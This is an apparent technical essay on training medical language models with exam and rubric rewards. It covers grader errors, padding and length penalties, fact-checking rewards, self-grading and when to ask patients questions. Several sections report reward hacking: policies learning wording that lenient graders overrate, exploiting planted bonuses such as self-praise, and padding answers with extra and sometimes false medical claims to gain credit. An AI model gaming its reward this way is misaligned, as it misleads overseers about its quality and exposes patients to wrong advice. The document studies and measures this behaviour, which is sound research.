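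Exam rewards are exact and take little compute, and MedMCQA alone has 182,822 training questions. A policy can't earn the reward through persuasive wording, because only its answer letter is checked. AlphaMed's results suggest that exam rewards can raise exam scores considerably, which rubric training in *ConRub-Med* did not. Rubrics cover what a patient needs besides the right answer. The two rewards have different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them.

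The Baichuan team trained in stages, first on questions with definite answers and then with rubrics. The policy therefore gains some diagnostic skill before it learns how to advise people. However, the later stage can weaken skills learned in the earlier one, as may have happened to the 32B model on MedXpertQA.

A developer could instead add the two scores, but would need to choose the weights carefully. Suppose one reply about the feverish child chooses the right level of care but explains it poorly, and scores 0.4 on the rubric. Another chooses the wrong level of care but is thorough and friendly, and scores 0.9. If the key makes up a share *λ* of the reward, the first reply gets *λ* + 0.4(1 − *λ*) and the second gets 0.9(1 − *λ*). The first gets the higher reward only if *λ* is more than one third. If *λ* is one fifth, the right decision gets 0.52 and the wrong one gets 0.72.

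A stricter rule would give no reward unless the answer matched the key. That would stop good presentation from making up for a wrong decision, but on hard questions most answers would score zero and the policy would learn little.

Training on a mix of exam questions and open questions avoids having to weight the two rewards against each other within a single answer. Exam questions would use an answer key, open questions would use rubrics, and GRPO would compare each answer only with other answers to the same question. The developer would still have to choose how many of each kind of question to include. This seems the most practical option for questions like the parent's original message, which has no answer key.

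### When exam scores reach the ceiling

In September 2026, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, claimed the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The score is self-reported (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*), and only partners and researchers can use the model, Darwin (TechTarget, *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*). Scores were already close to the limit in August 2025, when the company claimed 100% on the US licensing exam and GPT-5 got 97% (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2025, *OpenEvidence (AI for Docs) Gets 100% on US Medical Licensing Exam*).

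MedQA has been public since 2021, so a model may have been trained on its questions, and this doubt applies even to a perfect score. OpenEvidence itself raised this kind of objection after a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found that general-purpose models could outperform its product on several benchmarks, including MedQA. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, the company accused the researchers of "inattention to basic data contamination concerns".

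A letter reward also provides little training signal when accuracy is high. If a policy answers correctly 97% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be right for at least 78% of questions, and those groups will not affect training. Liu and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when they trained on PubMedQA questions. The reward rose quickly and levelled off after about 20 updates.

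Exam rewards are still useful for small models, such as the 8-billion-parameter AlphaMed, which misses about a quarter of MedQA questions. Harder tests also leave room for improvement. On MedXpertQA, the 70-billion-parameter AlphaMed scored 32.6, and *ConRub-Med* reports a score of 46.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although newer models may do better. Developers can also remove the answer options from exam questions, as Chen and colleagues did for HuatuoGPT-o1. But neither using harder tests nor removing the options would teach a model to ask for missing information.

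## Grader errors that training learns to exploit

Wording can mislead a grading model, unlike the software that checks exam answers. If certain wording regularly earns credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, training makes that wording more common, which is called grader exploitation. This happens without any intent by the policy, because GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, whether or not the grades are correct.

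### Errors that slow learning and errors that mislead it

Training can improve the policy even when the grader's error rate is high, if the errors are random. Suppose the grader credits an unmet criterion with probability *a* and rejects a met one with probability *b*. Meeting a criterion then raises its expected credit by 1 − *a* − *b*. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only this difference separates good answers from bad ones. As long as it is above zero, training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but more slowly.

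If the answers met about 30% of their criteria, the grader audit described earlier implies a difference of roughly 0.8 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even Qwen3-30B-A3B, which credited about half of the unmet criteria, could therefore train a policy if its errors were random.

Errors that depend on the wording of an answer are more dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders and checking software, and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the trained model still scored 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another, the checker wrongly credited any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its accuracy on arithmetic fell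 from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added exploitable errors to the reward when training on HealthBench. They gave each answer an ordinary rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the policy began to collect the bonus at the expense of its rubric score.

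| Training of Qwen3-4B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The policy began to exploit these three bonuses at very different times, ranging from step 68 to step 460. Exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training reinforced the feature along with the good content. The policy never exploited a fourth bonus, for a particular format, probably because it rarely produced that format by chance. A bonus of 0.5 is far larger than the credit for one criterion in a typical rubric, so the experiment is more useful for understanding how exploitation develops than for estimating how much damage to expect from an ordinary grader.

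### One policy, two graders

Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, measured exploitation without planting any faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions with model-written rubrics, in two runs that differed only in the grader: GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B is more accurate but costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weaker graders.

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 held-out questions. The training grader and the audit's panel of three stronger models both scored the answers. The panel had no role in training. Both graders used the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between their scores came from differences in how they judged the answers.

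The main measure is the exploitation rate, the share of newly gained credit that the whole panel rejects. For each criterion, *w* is its weight. *N* is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if all three panel models reject it, and 0 otherwise. With the sums taken over every criterion of every question,

exploitation rate = Σ(*w* × *N* × *J*) / Σ(*w* × *N*).

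Here is a made-up case with one answer about the feverish child at each of two checkpoints.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader at step 100 | Grader at step 125 | Panel at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names signs that call for urgent care | 10 | no | yes | all three accept |
| Explains how to offer fluids and how often | 5 | no | yes | all three reject |
| Asks whether the child is passing urine | 5 | no | yes | two of three reject |
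| Says that the dose depends on weight | 4 | yes | yes | all three reject |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20. The panel unanimously rejects only the fluids criterion, which has a weight of 5, so the rate is 5/20, or 25%. Under a majority rule, it would be 50%. The false credit for the dose doesn't count because the grader had already given it at step 100.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of newly gained credit that was for criteria no panel model marked as met rose from 39% to 65% over the run. When the researchers repeated the run with larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

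With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as evidence that a stronger grader reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But the rate may reflect ordinary grading error rather than exploitation, because about 15% of the credit this grader gave to answers from the untrained policy was already false by the audit panel's majority vote.

The rise under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain that way, since about 31% of the credit it gave was already false before training. The measure itself could still account for some of the rise, because as a policy runs out of real improvements, false credits make up a larger share of new credits even if they become no more common. However, the GPT-OSS-120B run also stopped improving on HealthBench after about step 300, and its false-credit rate didn't rise.

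The strongest evidence of harm comes from scores assigned by GPT-4.1, which wasn't the training grader. The researchers used it to grade both policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations every 50 steps.

| Step | HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-OSS-120B run | Panel's score, GPT-4o-mini run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 24.6 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 36.5 |
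| 250 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 37.9 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 | 37.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 | 36.0 |

The two runs were close for the first 200 steps, about two passes through the data. The run graded by GPT-4o-mini then declined, while the other kept improving until about step 350. Random grading errors should have slowed improvement rather than caused a decline, so this pattern suggests that the policy had learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini overrated. The paper reports that the decline erased 25% of the gain up to the peak, but its scores put the figure at 19%. The policy trained with the weaker grader still finished 6.3 points above the untrained model, compared with 10.2 points for the other.

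Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, so their error bars cover the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. The 1.5-point drop on HealthBench could easily be chance on its own. It is more convincing because the panel's score also fell late in the run and larger policies gave similar results.

A unanimous vote by the panel's three judges is also weaker evidence than it might seem. The panel's unanimous rejections matched medical experts' marks barely better than GPT-OSS-120B did alone, so when the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagree about a criterion, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges made such correlated errors that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections,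 but the rates are lower bounds only if those rejections are correct.

### What the graders credited by mistake

To find out why the graders gave false credit, the researchers collected 53,447 cases from the two medical runs and two similar runs on science questions. They had GPT-5.4 describe the fault in each case from the criterion and the graders' explanations, in one sentence that left out the subject matter. They then grouped these descriptions into three types. The examples below are invented.

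| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the answer says | Why the credit is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises small sips of fluid and urgent care if the child has no wet nappy for 8 hours | "Offer small sips every few minutes." | The answer omits the warning about urine |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | States that the dose of fever medicine depends on the child's weight | "Give a fever medicine made for children." | The grader assumes the parent will work out the dose from the weight |
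| Accepting the right topic in place of the right claim | 29.4% | States that trouble breathing with a fever needs emergency care | "Fever can make children breathe faster, so keep an eye on it." | The answer mentions breathing but gives weaker advice |

In all three mistakes, the grader rewards an answer that only comes close to what a physician wanted. The missing part may matter most to a parent. In the last example, the policy would earn full credit for advice that could delay emergency care.

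The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was similar for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. The policy therefore doesn't seem to have learned a single trick like the one in the "python" experiment. It probably learned to mention more of the topics that rubrics tend to cover, which earned it both deserved and undeserved credit. Because answers that make the right claim nearly always mention the right topic, this would fit Wang, Hao and colleagues' finding that policies quickly discover grader errors linked to features of good answers. It could also explain why the exploitation rate was already high at the first measurement.

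Splitting compound criteria might prevent many of the errors in the first row. The graders made these errors even though the grading prompt told them that an answer must satisfy every part. Separate criteria for the sips and the urine warning would make the mistake less likely, but they would also give the policy credit for doing half of what the physician asked.

### A warning signal without a panel

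Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when training had stopped helping. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, uses only the policy and the rubrics. It compares how the policy writes with and without being given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy is given 300 questions with their rubrics and writes ten answers to each. The software then calculates the log-probability that the policy assigns to each token of these answers, once given the question and rubric and once given only the question. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. It is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric, which makes them more probable when the rubric is present.

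Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it. The gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about 67% as probable without the rubric. If training later narrows the gap to −0.2, the figure rises to about 82%. The policy is then more likely to write the kind of answer it would write with the rubric, even when the rubric isn't in its prompt.

Answers written with the rubric in view make a useful target because they score well. The untrained policy scored about 75 out of 100 with the panel when it was shown the rubric and 25 when it wasn't. During training in the GPT-4o-mini run, its score without the rubric never rose above 38.

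In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the training grader's score was still at or near its highest at the end, so that score alone would not have revealed a problem. Longer answers can't explain the pattern, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

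However, stopping at the right time recovers only part of the loss. The GPT-4o-mini run scored 1.5 points higher on HealthBench at its peak than at the end, but the two runs finished 3.9 points apart. The signal also uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't reveal a bad rubric. The same researchers found that even correct grading can favour worse answers.

### When the training grader also marks the test

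These results cast some doubt on the 2025 experiments that introduced rubric rewards to medicine. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to assign rewards in training and to grade the final HealthBench answers. Any undeserved credit their policies learned to get in training could therefore also have raised their test scores.

Their baselines also learned from GPT-4o-mini, but unlike the rubric-trained policies, the one trained on ratings without a rubric could not learn what GPT-4o-mini accepts as meeting a criterion. The reported advantage of up to 31% may therefore be too large. At least part of it is probably real, because Mahmoud and colleagues' policy, which was about the same size and learned from the same grader, gained almost 8 points at its peak when GPT-4.1 marked the test. Regrading the saved answers with another model would help show how much of the advantage is real, without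 any new training.

*InfiMed-ORBIT* used different models to grade responses in training and in testing, so its gains can't come from errors peculiar to the training grader. The table below adds Qwen3-8B and each grader's agreement with GPT-4.1 to the comparison of training graders described earlier. GPT-OSS-120B graded every test, and the untrained policy scored 7.2.

| Training grader | Agreement with GPT-4.1 (kappa) | Trained policy's HealthBench-Hard score |
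|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 0.24 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.42 | 17.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 17.2 |

The paper's claim that stronger graders consistently produce better policies holds if strength means size within the Qwen family, but not if it means agreement with GPT-4.1. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 at least as well as the 30-billion-parameter model did, yet it trained a worse policy. GPT-OSS-20B had the best agreement of the four graders but trained the second-best policy, although its run lasted 140 steps instead of 200.

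One comparison suggests that the scores don't mainly reflect the quirks of a model family. If they did, a policy trained on grades from GPT-OSS-20B, which is closely related to the test grader, should have had an advantage, but none appeared. However, Wang and colleagues compared the graders only on finished policies, so these tests wouldn't have shown whether a policy had peaked early and then declined, as in the GPT-4o-mini run.

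A lenient test grader can raise a model's score even without training. On HealthBench-Hard, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 7.0 when graded by GPT-4.1 and 24.4 when graded by a more lenient model. A paper that used GPT-4.1 before training and the more lenient grader afterwards could report a 17-point gain for a model that hadn't changed.

### A model that grades itself

In the extreme case, the policy and the grader are the same model, which saves computation but means they share factual errors. If the model has learned the wrong dose of a medicine, it may write that dose in its answer and then mark it correct under a criterion that requires "a correct dose". A criterion that states the right dose makes the error much easier to catch.

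Ye, Yue and colleagues at Ant Group tested self-grading in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025). Before any training, Qwen3-32B scored its own HealthBench-Hard answers at 28.8, while GPT-4.1 scored the same model at 14.7. They then trained Qwen3-32B on the other 4,000 HealthBench conversations, using its own scores as the reward and updating the grader along with the policy.

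The self-graded policy did better than that first comparison suggests. GPT-4.1 scored it at 48.6 or 50.0, depending on a sampling setting, compared with 44.6 for a policy that learned from a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two policies, but it does not explain the improvement over 14.7.

Generous marks do little harm if every answer benefits about equally. Qwen3-32B was also a fairly good judge of which criteria an answer met, scoring 67.0 against physicians' marks, not far below GPT-4.1's 70.9. Although the model graded itself, the training updates applied only to its answers, not to its marking, so it gained no direct reward for becoming more lenient. Ye and colleagues found that its grading skill did not decline during the self-graded run.

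They also tried adding 1,000 examples of GPT-4.1's grading to the training data, so that the model would learn to grade as well as to answer. This raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's score from 35.4 to 38.0, with Qwen3-32B as the test grader, but lowered the larger model's. Qwen3-8B's training also broke down after about 600 steps, when the model began to produce repetitive text.

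## Why rubric training makes answers longer

Training on health rubrics would tend to lengthen answers even if the grader made no mistakes, because most criteria are presence criteria, which give credit for including a particular fact, warning or format. An extra sentence may meet another of these. It lowers the score only if the rubric also has an absence criterion against what it adds, such as a false claim or needless jargon.

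Mahmoud and colleagues measured the imbalance by having a language model classify by type all 12,956 criteria for 500 questions from the collection they trained on. They then did the same for HealthBench. The table gives each type's share of the total weight.

| What the criterion asks for | Training collection | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, topic or list | 70.6% | 48.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% |
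| A style or format | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Avoidance of something specific | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The remaining 1% or so fits neither group. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble. HealthBench is less lopsided partly because its physicians also wrote penalties, whereas every weight in the training collection is positive.

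### An example in which padding pays

Suppose we grade two answers to the parent of the feverish child with a made-up rubric that gives presence criteria 89% of the weight. The short answer only names the danger signs and explains how to offer fluids. The padded answer adds three paragraphs on other topics, one of which wrongly says that a temperature above 39°C always means a bacterial infection.

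| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names signs that call for urgent care | 10 | yes | yes |
| Explains how to offer fluids | 5 | yes | yes |
| Lists common causes of fever | 4 | no | yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | no | yes |
| Mentions clothing and room temperature | 3 | no | yes |
| Contains no incorrect medical statements | 3 | yes | no |
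| Share of the 28 points | | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The padded answer scores much higher despite the error. A second false claim wouldn't lower its score, because the answer has already failed the only criterion about errors. The extra paragraphs may also make the danger signs harder to find, and this rubric doesn't penalise that. Training would therefore make both the padding and the false claim more likely.

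Speculative additions also raise the expected score. A sentence with a one-in-five chance of meeting a 4-point criterion adds 0.8 points on average. If it also has a 5% chance of introducing the answer's first error, at a penalty of 3 points, it loses 0.15 points on average, leaving a net gain of 0.65.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether higher rubric scores meant better answers, using the medical policy they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of their two graders. The three judge models on their audit panel compared its answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without. Without the rubric, each judge received every pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7.

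The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Of the 432 cases where neither way of judging produced a tie, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it in 304, and the reverse happened in 8.

The ratings below are averages over the three judges, without the rubric. The last column repeats the comparison on HealthBench conversations.

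| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training made answers more complete, even according to judges who couldn't see the rubric. It also lengthened the average answer from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

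Part of the reversal comes from instructing the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale is also based on the number of errors, not their share of the answer. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. On that scale, the drop from 4.85 to 4.00 corresponds to roughly one more false claim in an answer nearly three times as long. The average sentence may therefore be no less reliable than before, but the extra false claim still matters if a parent acts on it.

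A separate count of claims also supports this. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training and found that answers that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims, with a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between the number of presence criteria met and the share of claims that were false was about zero.

The effect was much weaker on HealthBench, where answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the trained policy in 68% of conversations when they had the rubric, and the untrained model in 57% when they didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's better balance of criteria. That balance can't explain the ratings made without the rubric, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges didn't see them. The policy probably padded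 its answers less in these conversations.

None of this proves that the mix of criteria caused the padding. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational, because they didn't train a matching policy on rubrics with more absence criteria. They suggest reweighting the criteria or adding targeted penalties as the next experiment.

The changes during training mostly fit their explanation. Credit for presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% of the available weight, while credit for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. However, credit for having no incorrect statements rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the lower correctness ratings. Grader errors also seem to contribute. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run that used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and by 0.95 in the one that used GPT-OSS-120B.

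### What other developers saw

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical consultations. It shows a similar trade-off on HealthBench-Hard, this time with physicians' criteria and GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training consultations | Completeness | Accuracy | Communication quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 24.1 | 57.5 |
| 2,082 | 38.1 | 31.8 | 45.3 |
| About 8,000 | 42.0 | 33.6 | 46.7 |
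| 28,000 | 48.9 | 38.1 | 42.1 |

HealthBench has about five completeness criteria for every communication criterion, so gaining 48 points on completeness while losing 15 on communication greatly improves the total score. Wang and colleagues call the fall in communication quality slight and attribute it to safety constraints in the rubrics, but longer answers could explain the fall equally well. Of HealthBench's seven themes, the model improved least on response depth, which tests whether an answer gives the right amount of detail, rising from 5.1 to 13.4.

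The rise in accuracy is compatible with the lower correctness ratings in Mahmoud and colleagues' study because the two measures differ. Accuracy criteria make up 33% of HealthBench, while absence criteria of every kind carry only 22.5% of the weight. Many accuracy criteria must therefore give points for stating a particular correct fact. A policy can earn those points by stating more facts, even if it also makes more false claims that no criterion covers.

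*Baichuan-M3* reports that Baichuan's previous model, after meeting most of the common criteria, gained marginal points by adding rarer clinical details, which raised the risk of false claims. The developers also saw needlessly long answers and defensive stock phrases. They blame rubrics written from the question alone, which become predictable because they stay the same throughout training.

### Penalties for length

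The most direct remedy is to subtract points for length, but the penalty has to start early enough to affect padded answers. In *ConRub-Med*, it starts at 6,144 tokens, or about 25,000 characters of English. Even the padded answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study averaged less than a quarter of that length, so the penalty can stop extremely long answers but not ordinary padding. Every trained version in the main comparison in *ConRub-Med* has the same penalty, so its effect on length or quality is unknown.

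OpenAI now corrects for answer length in HealthBench Professional, its 2026 benchmark of tasks for clinicians, by subtracting 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. *InclusionMed* (2026), a study that uses the benchmark, applies the adjustment to each answer's grade before averaging.

An adjustment of this size can change how large a training gain looks. On HealthBench, the score of Mahmoud and colleagues' policy rose from 21.2 to 30.8 as its answers grew. Under the HealthBench Professional rule, the extra length would cancel about 4 of those 9.6 points. The rule can also affect rankings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scores 48.1 on the benchmark and physicians score 43.7. The rule deducts as many points as that 4.4-point gap for about 1,500 extra characters.

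OpenAI has also reported length-adjusted scores for the original HealthBench. For a preview of GPT-5.6, LLMReference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a raw score of 55.6 and an average answer length of 1,764 characters. The adjusted score is higher than the raw one, so this version of the adjustment apparently rewards short answers as well as penalising long ones.

Not all developers adjust their headline scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, gives an unadjusted headline score of 59.2 on HealthBench Professional for its rubric-trained model. The Decoder gives 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, but that figure, from OpenAI, probably includes the length adjustment, in which case the two scores aren't comparable.

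If a developer used the same adjustment as a training penalty, it would discourage pure filler but not much else. Meeting a criterion worth 5 of 50 available points adds 10 points to the score, which offsets the penalty for 3,400 characters. The penalty for a 150-character sentence is 0.44 points, so adding the sentence raises the expected score if it has more than about a 4% chance of meeting that criterion. A much larger penalty would deter such guesses, but it could also lead the policy to drop useful warnings.

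Wang and colleagues' run on only the hardest consultations produced shorter answers and a lower total score than their run on all the consultations. Communication quality was also slightly worse, despite the shorter answers (51.6 against 53.3). The run had fewer updates in which answers could lengthen.

### Penalties for wrong claims

A developer can instead penalize false additions. *ConRub-Med* does this with three-state scoring, in which wrong content scores −1. Replacing yes-or-no marks with this scoring raised the average score on six medical tests, including HealthBench-Hard, from 49.3 to 51.5.

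The final model, which also uses pairwise comparisons to break ties, gave the shortest answers of the versions compared. The paper suggests that yes-or-no marks had led to answers that touched on as many criteria as possible, even with unsupported content. It cites the higher training rewards in the yes-or-no runs (about 0.79, compared with 0.75) as a sign of this, but those rewards are on different scales because only the three-state version deducts points for errors. The answer lengths are better evidence, although each version was trained only once.

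### A separate fact checker

The *ConRub-Med* grader relies on its own medical knowledge to spot a wrong claim. Baichuan built a system that looks claims up.

First, an 8-billion-parameter model splits each answer into single-fact claims that make sense on their own. For example, "Offer small sips, because vomiting can dehydrate her" contains one claim about sips and another about vomiting. The developers trained this model on GPT-5's output because GPT-5 itself was too slow. A second system then searches medical sources such as clinical guidelines until it has enough evidence to label each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

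One round of training can generate thousands of claims, far too many to search for individually. But different answers to the same question share many claims, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims with identical wording or similar meaning. The share of claims with a stored verdict rose from under 40% early in training to about 80%, and the number of searches fell by roughly 85%.

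The drawback is that two claims with slightly different doses can look the same, so an unsafe dose might receive the verdict for a safe one. *Baichuan-M3* says a later step handles this problem, but that step also groups claims by similarity, so it isn't clear how it would tell the doses apart.

Turning the verdicts into a reward is hard. Penalizing the share of claims that are false encourages padding too. If 2 out of 10 claims are false, adding 10 true but useless statements cuts the share from 20% to 10% without correcting anything. A strict penalty can push the policy towards answers that are too short to be useful.

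Baichuan's solution is to merge claims with similar meanings, so that restating a true fact in new words earns nothing. Each remaining claim gets a weight *w*, which measures how closely it resembles the most similar sentence in the answer. The penalty is the weighted share of claims that the checker refuted or couldn't confirm:

penalty = Σ(*w* for refuted and uncertain claims) / Σ(*w* for all claims).

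The developers want to penalize errors in central statements more than errors in side remarks, but how closely a fact resembles a sentence is a poor measure of its clinical importance. A trivial fact that has its own sentence would match that sentence almost perfectly and get a high weight, so ten different trivial facts could still dilute the penalty.

The reward is the rubric score *s* minus *λ* times the penalty. The multiplier *λ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(*s* − 0.85))) is close to 0 when the rubric score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. This is meant to let the policy learn to write useful answers before false claims reduce the reward much. The next table applies the formula to answers with a penalty of 0.20.

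| Rubric score | Multiplier | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With this many doubtful claims, an answer that scores 0.80 on the rubric receives a higher reward than one that scores 0.95. Training would then favour the less complete answer, even though it is no more accurate. This reversal occurs only when the penalty exceeds 0.08, which is plausible because 8.3% of claims were refuted or uncertain in the model version trained without the fact reward.

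Baichuan tested the result with HealthBench-Hallu, which checks the claims in a model's answers to HealthBench questions. The combined rate in the table counts each uncertain claim as half a refuted one.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted | Uncertain | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the fact reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
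| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The fact reward nearly halved the combined rate and lowered the rubric score by about one point. This is the clearest measured benefit of any remedy here, because the comparison isolates the fact reward and measures errors directly. But the test uses largely the same checking system as the training reward, with GPT-5 to extract the claims and fresh searches in place of stored verdicts. If the policy had learned to phrase false claims so that the checker accepts them, the test could miss them. The rate is also a share of claims, so it can fall when answers add true claims, even if they contain just as many false ones. The number of false claims per answer would be a more direct measure of a patient's exposure to errors.

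Baichuan's developers also tested whether the remaining false claims matched what the model had learned. Only 44.9% were fully consistent with the model's stored knowledge. The rest conflicted with it at least partly, so better training might still prevent many of them. The developers nonetheless conclude that most of the false claims were "honest errors", in which the model repeats a mistaken fact it has stored.

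### Changing the rubrics during training

A fact checker doesn't catch statements that are true but useless. To address these, Baichuan adds criteria during training. A model searches for high-scoring answers with faults the rubric misses, then drafts criteria against those faults for experts to review. This method is well suited to catching padding, because padded answers are likely to score well.

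After the developers retire a criterion against padding, padding could come back and continue until it is common enough for the criterion to be restored. The test of the fact reward doesn't measure how much the changing rubrics contribute, because the two versions of the model differ only in that reward.

### When the longer answer is better

Some of the added length is useful. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.8 for completeness on HealthBench-Hard, so its answers left out most of what physicians wanted. For the parent of a feverish child, a missing danger sign could matter far more than three needless sentences. When Mahmoud and colleagues' judges compared answers without the rubric, under instructions that favoured brevity, they still preferred the trained policy's longer answers in 43% of the HealthBench conversations they didn't judge a tie.

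The right length also depends on who is asking. A doctor who wants a full treatment plan may need 4,000 characters, while the parent needs to know within the first few lines whether to leave for the hospital. A fixed allowance of 2,000 characters ignores this difference. Criteria written for each question could be more flexible. For instance, they could give credit for danger signs only if they appear at the start of the answer, so the parent would see them first even in a long answer.

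## Rewarding questions to the patient

The parent's message about the feverish child leaves out facts that a doctor would want to know, so the most useful reply may include a question. But a question delays the advice, and the parent has to find out the answer and type it in. It is worth asking only if the expected improvement in the advice outweighs the delay and effort:

value of a question = expected quality of the advice after the reply − expected quality of the best advice available now − cost of asking.

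### The same question about two children

Suppose the missing fact is whether the two-year-old is passing urine as usual. In this made-up example, one in five such children isn't and needs to go to hospital. The table rates each outcome from 0 to 100.

| Advice | Passing urine (80%) | Not passing urine (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for her at home | 100 | 20 | 84 |
| Take her to hospital | 70 | 95 | 75 |
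| Ask, then give the better advice | 100 | 95 | 99 |

Without the missing fact, the best choice is home care, which averages 84 points. Asking raises the average to 99. If we deduct 2 points for the delay and effort, the net gain from asking is 13 points.

If the child were six weeks old, a temperature of 39.2°C would need urgent medical assessment whether or not the baby was passing urine normally. Both replies would lead to the same advice, so asking about urine would have a value of −2, or lower if the delay were dangerous.

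The reply can also make its advice conditional on the missing fact instead of waiting for it, for example, "Take her to hospital if she has stopped passing urine, and otherwise care for her at home." If the parent applies the condition correctly, this advice also averages 99, with no delay. Conditional advice works well for one or two conditions that the parent can check, but badly when each possible answer leads to a different plan or when the user can't judge the condition, such as whether two medicines interact.

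Under physicians' criteria, an answer can sometimes give conditional advice instead of asking a question. Wang and colleagues cite a HealthBench conversation about severe mood swings a month after childbirth. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user to contact emergency services if she has thoughts of harming herself or others, even if it doesn't ask whether she has them.

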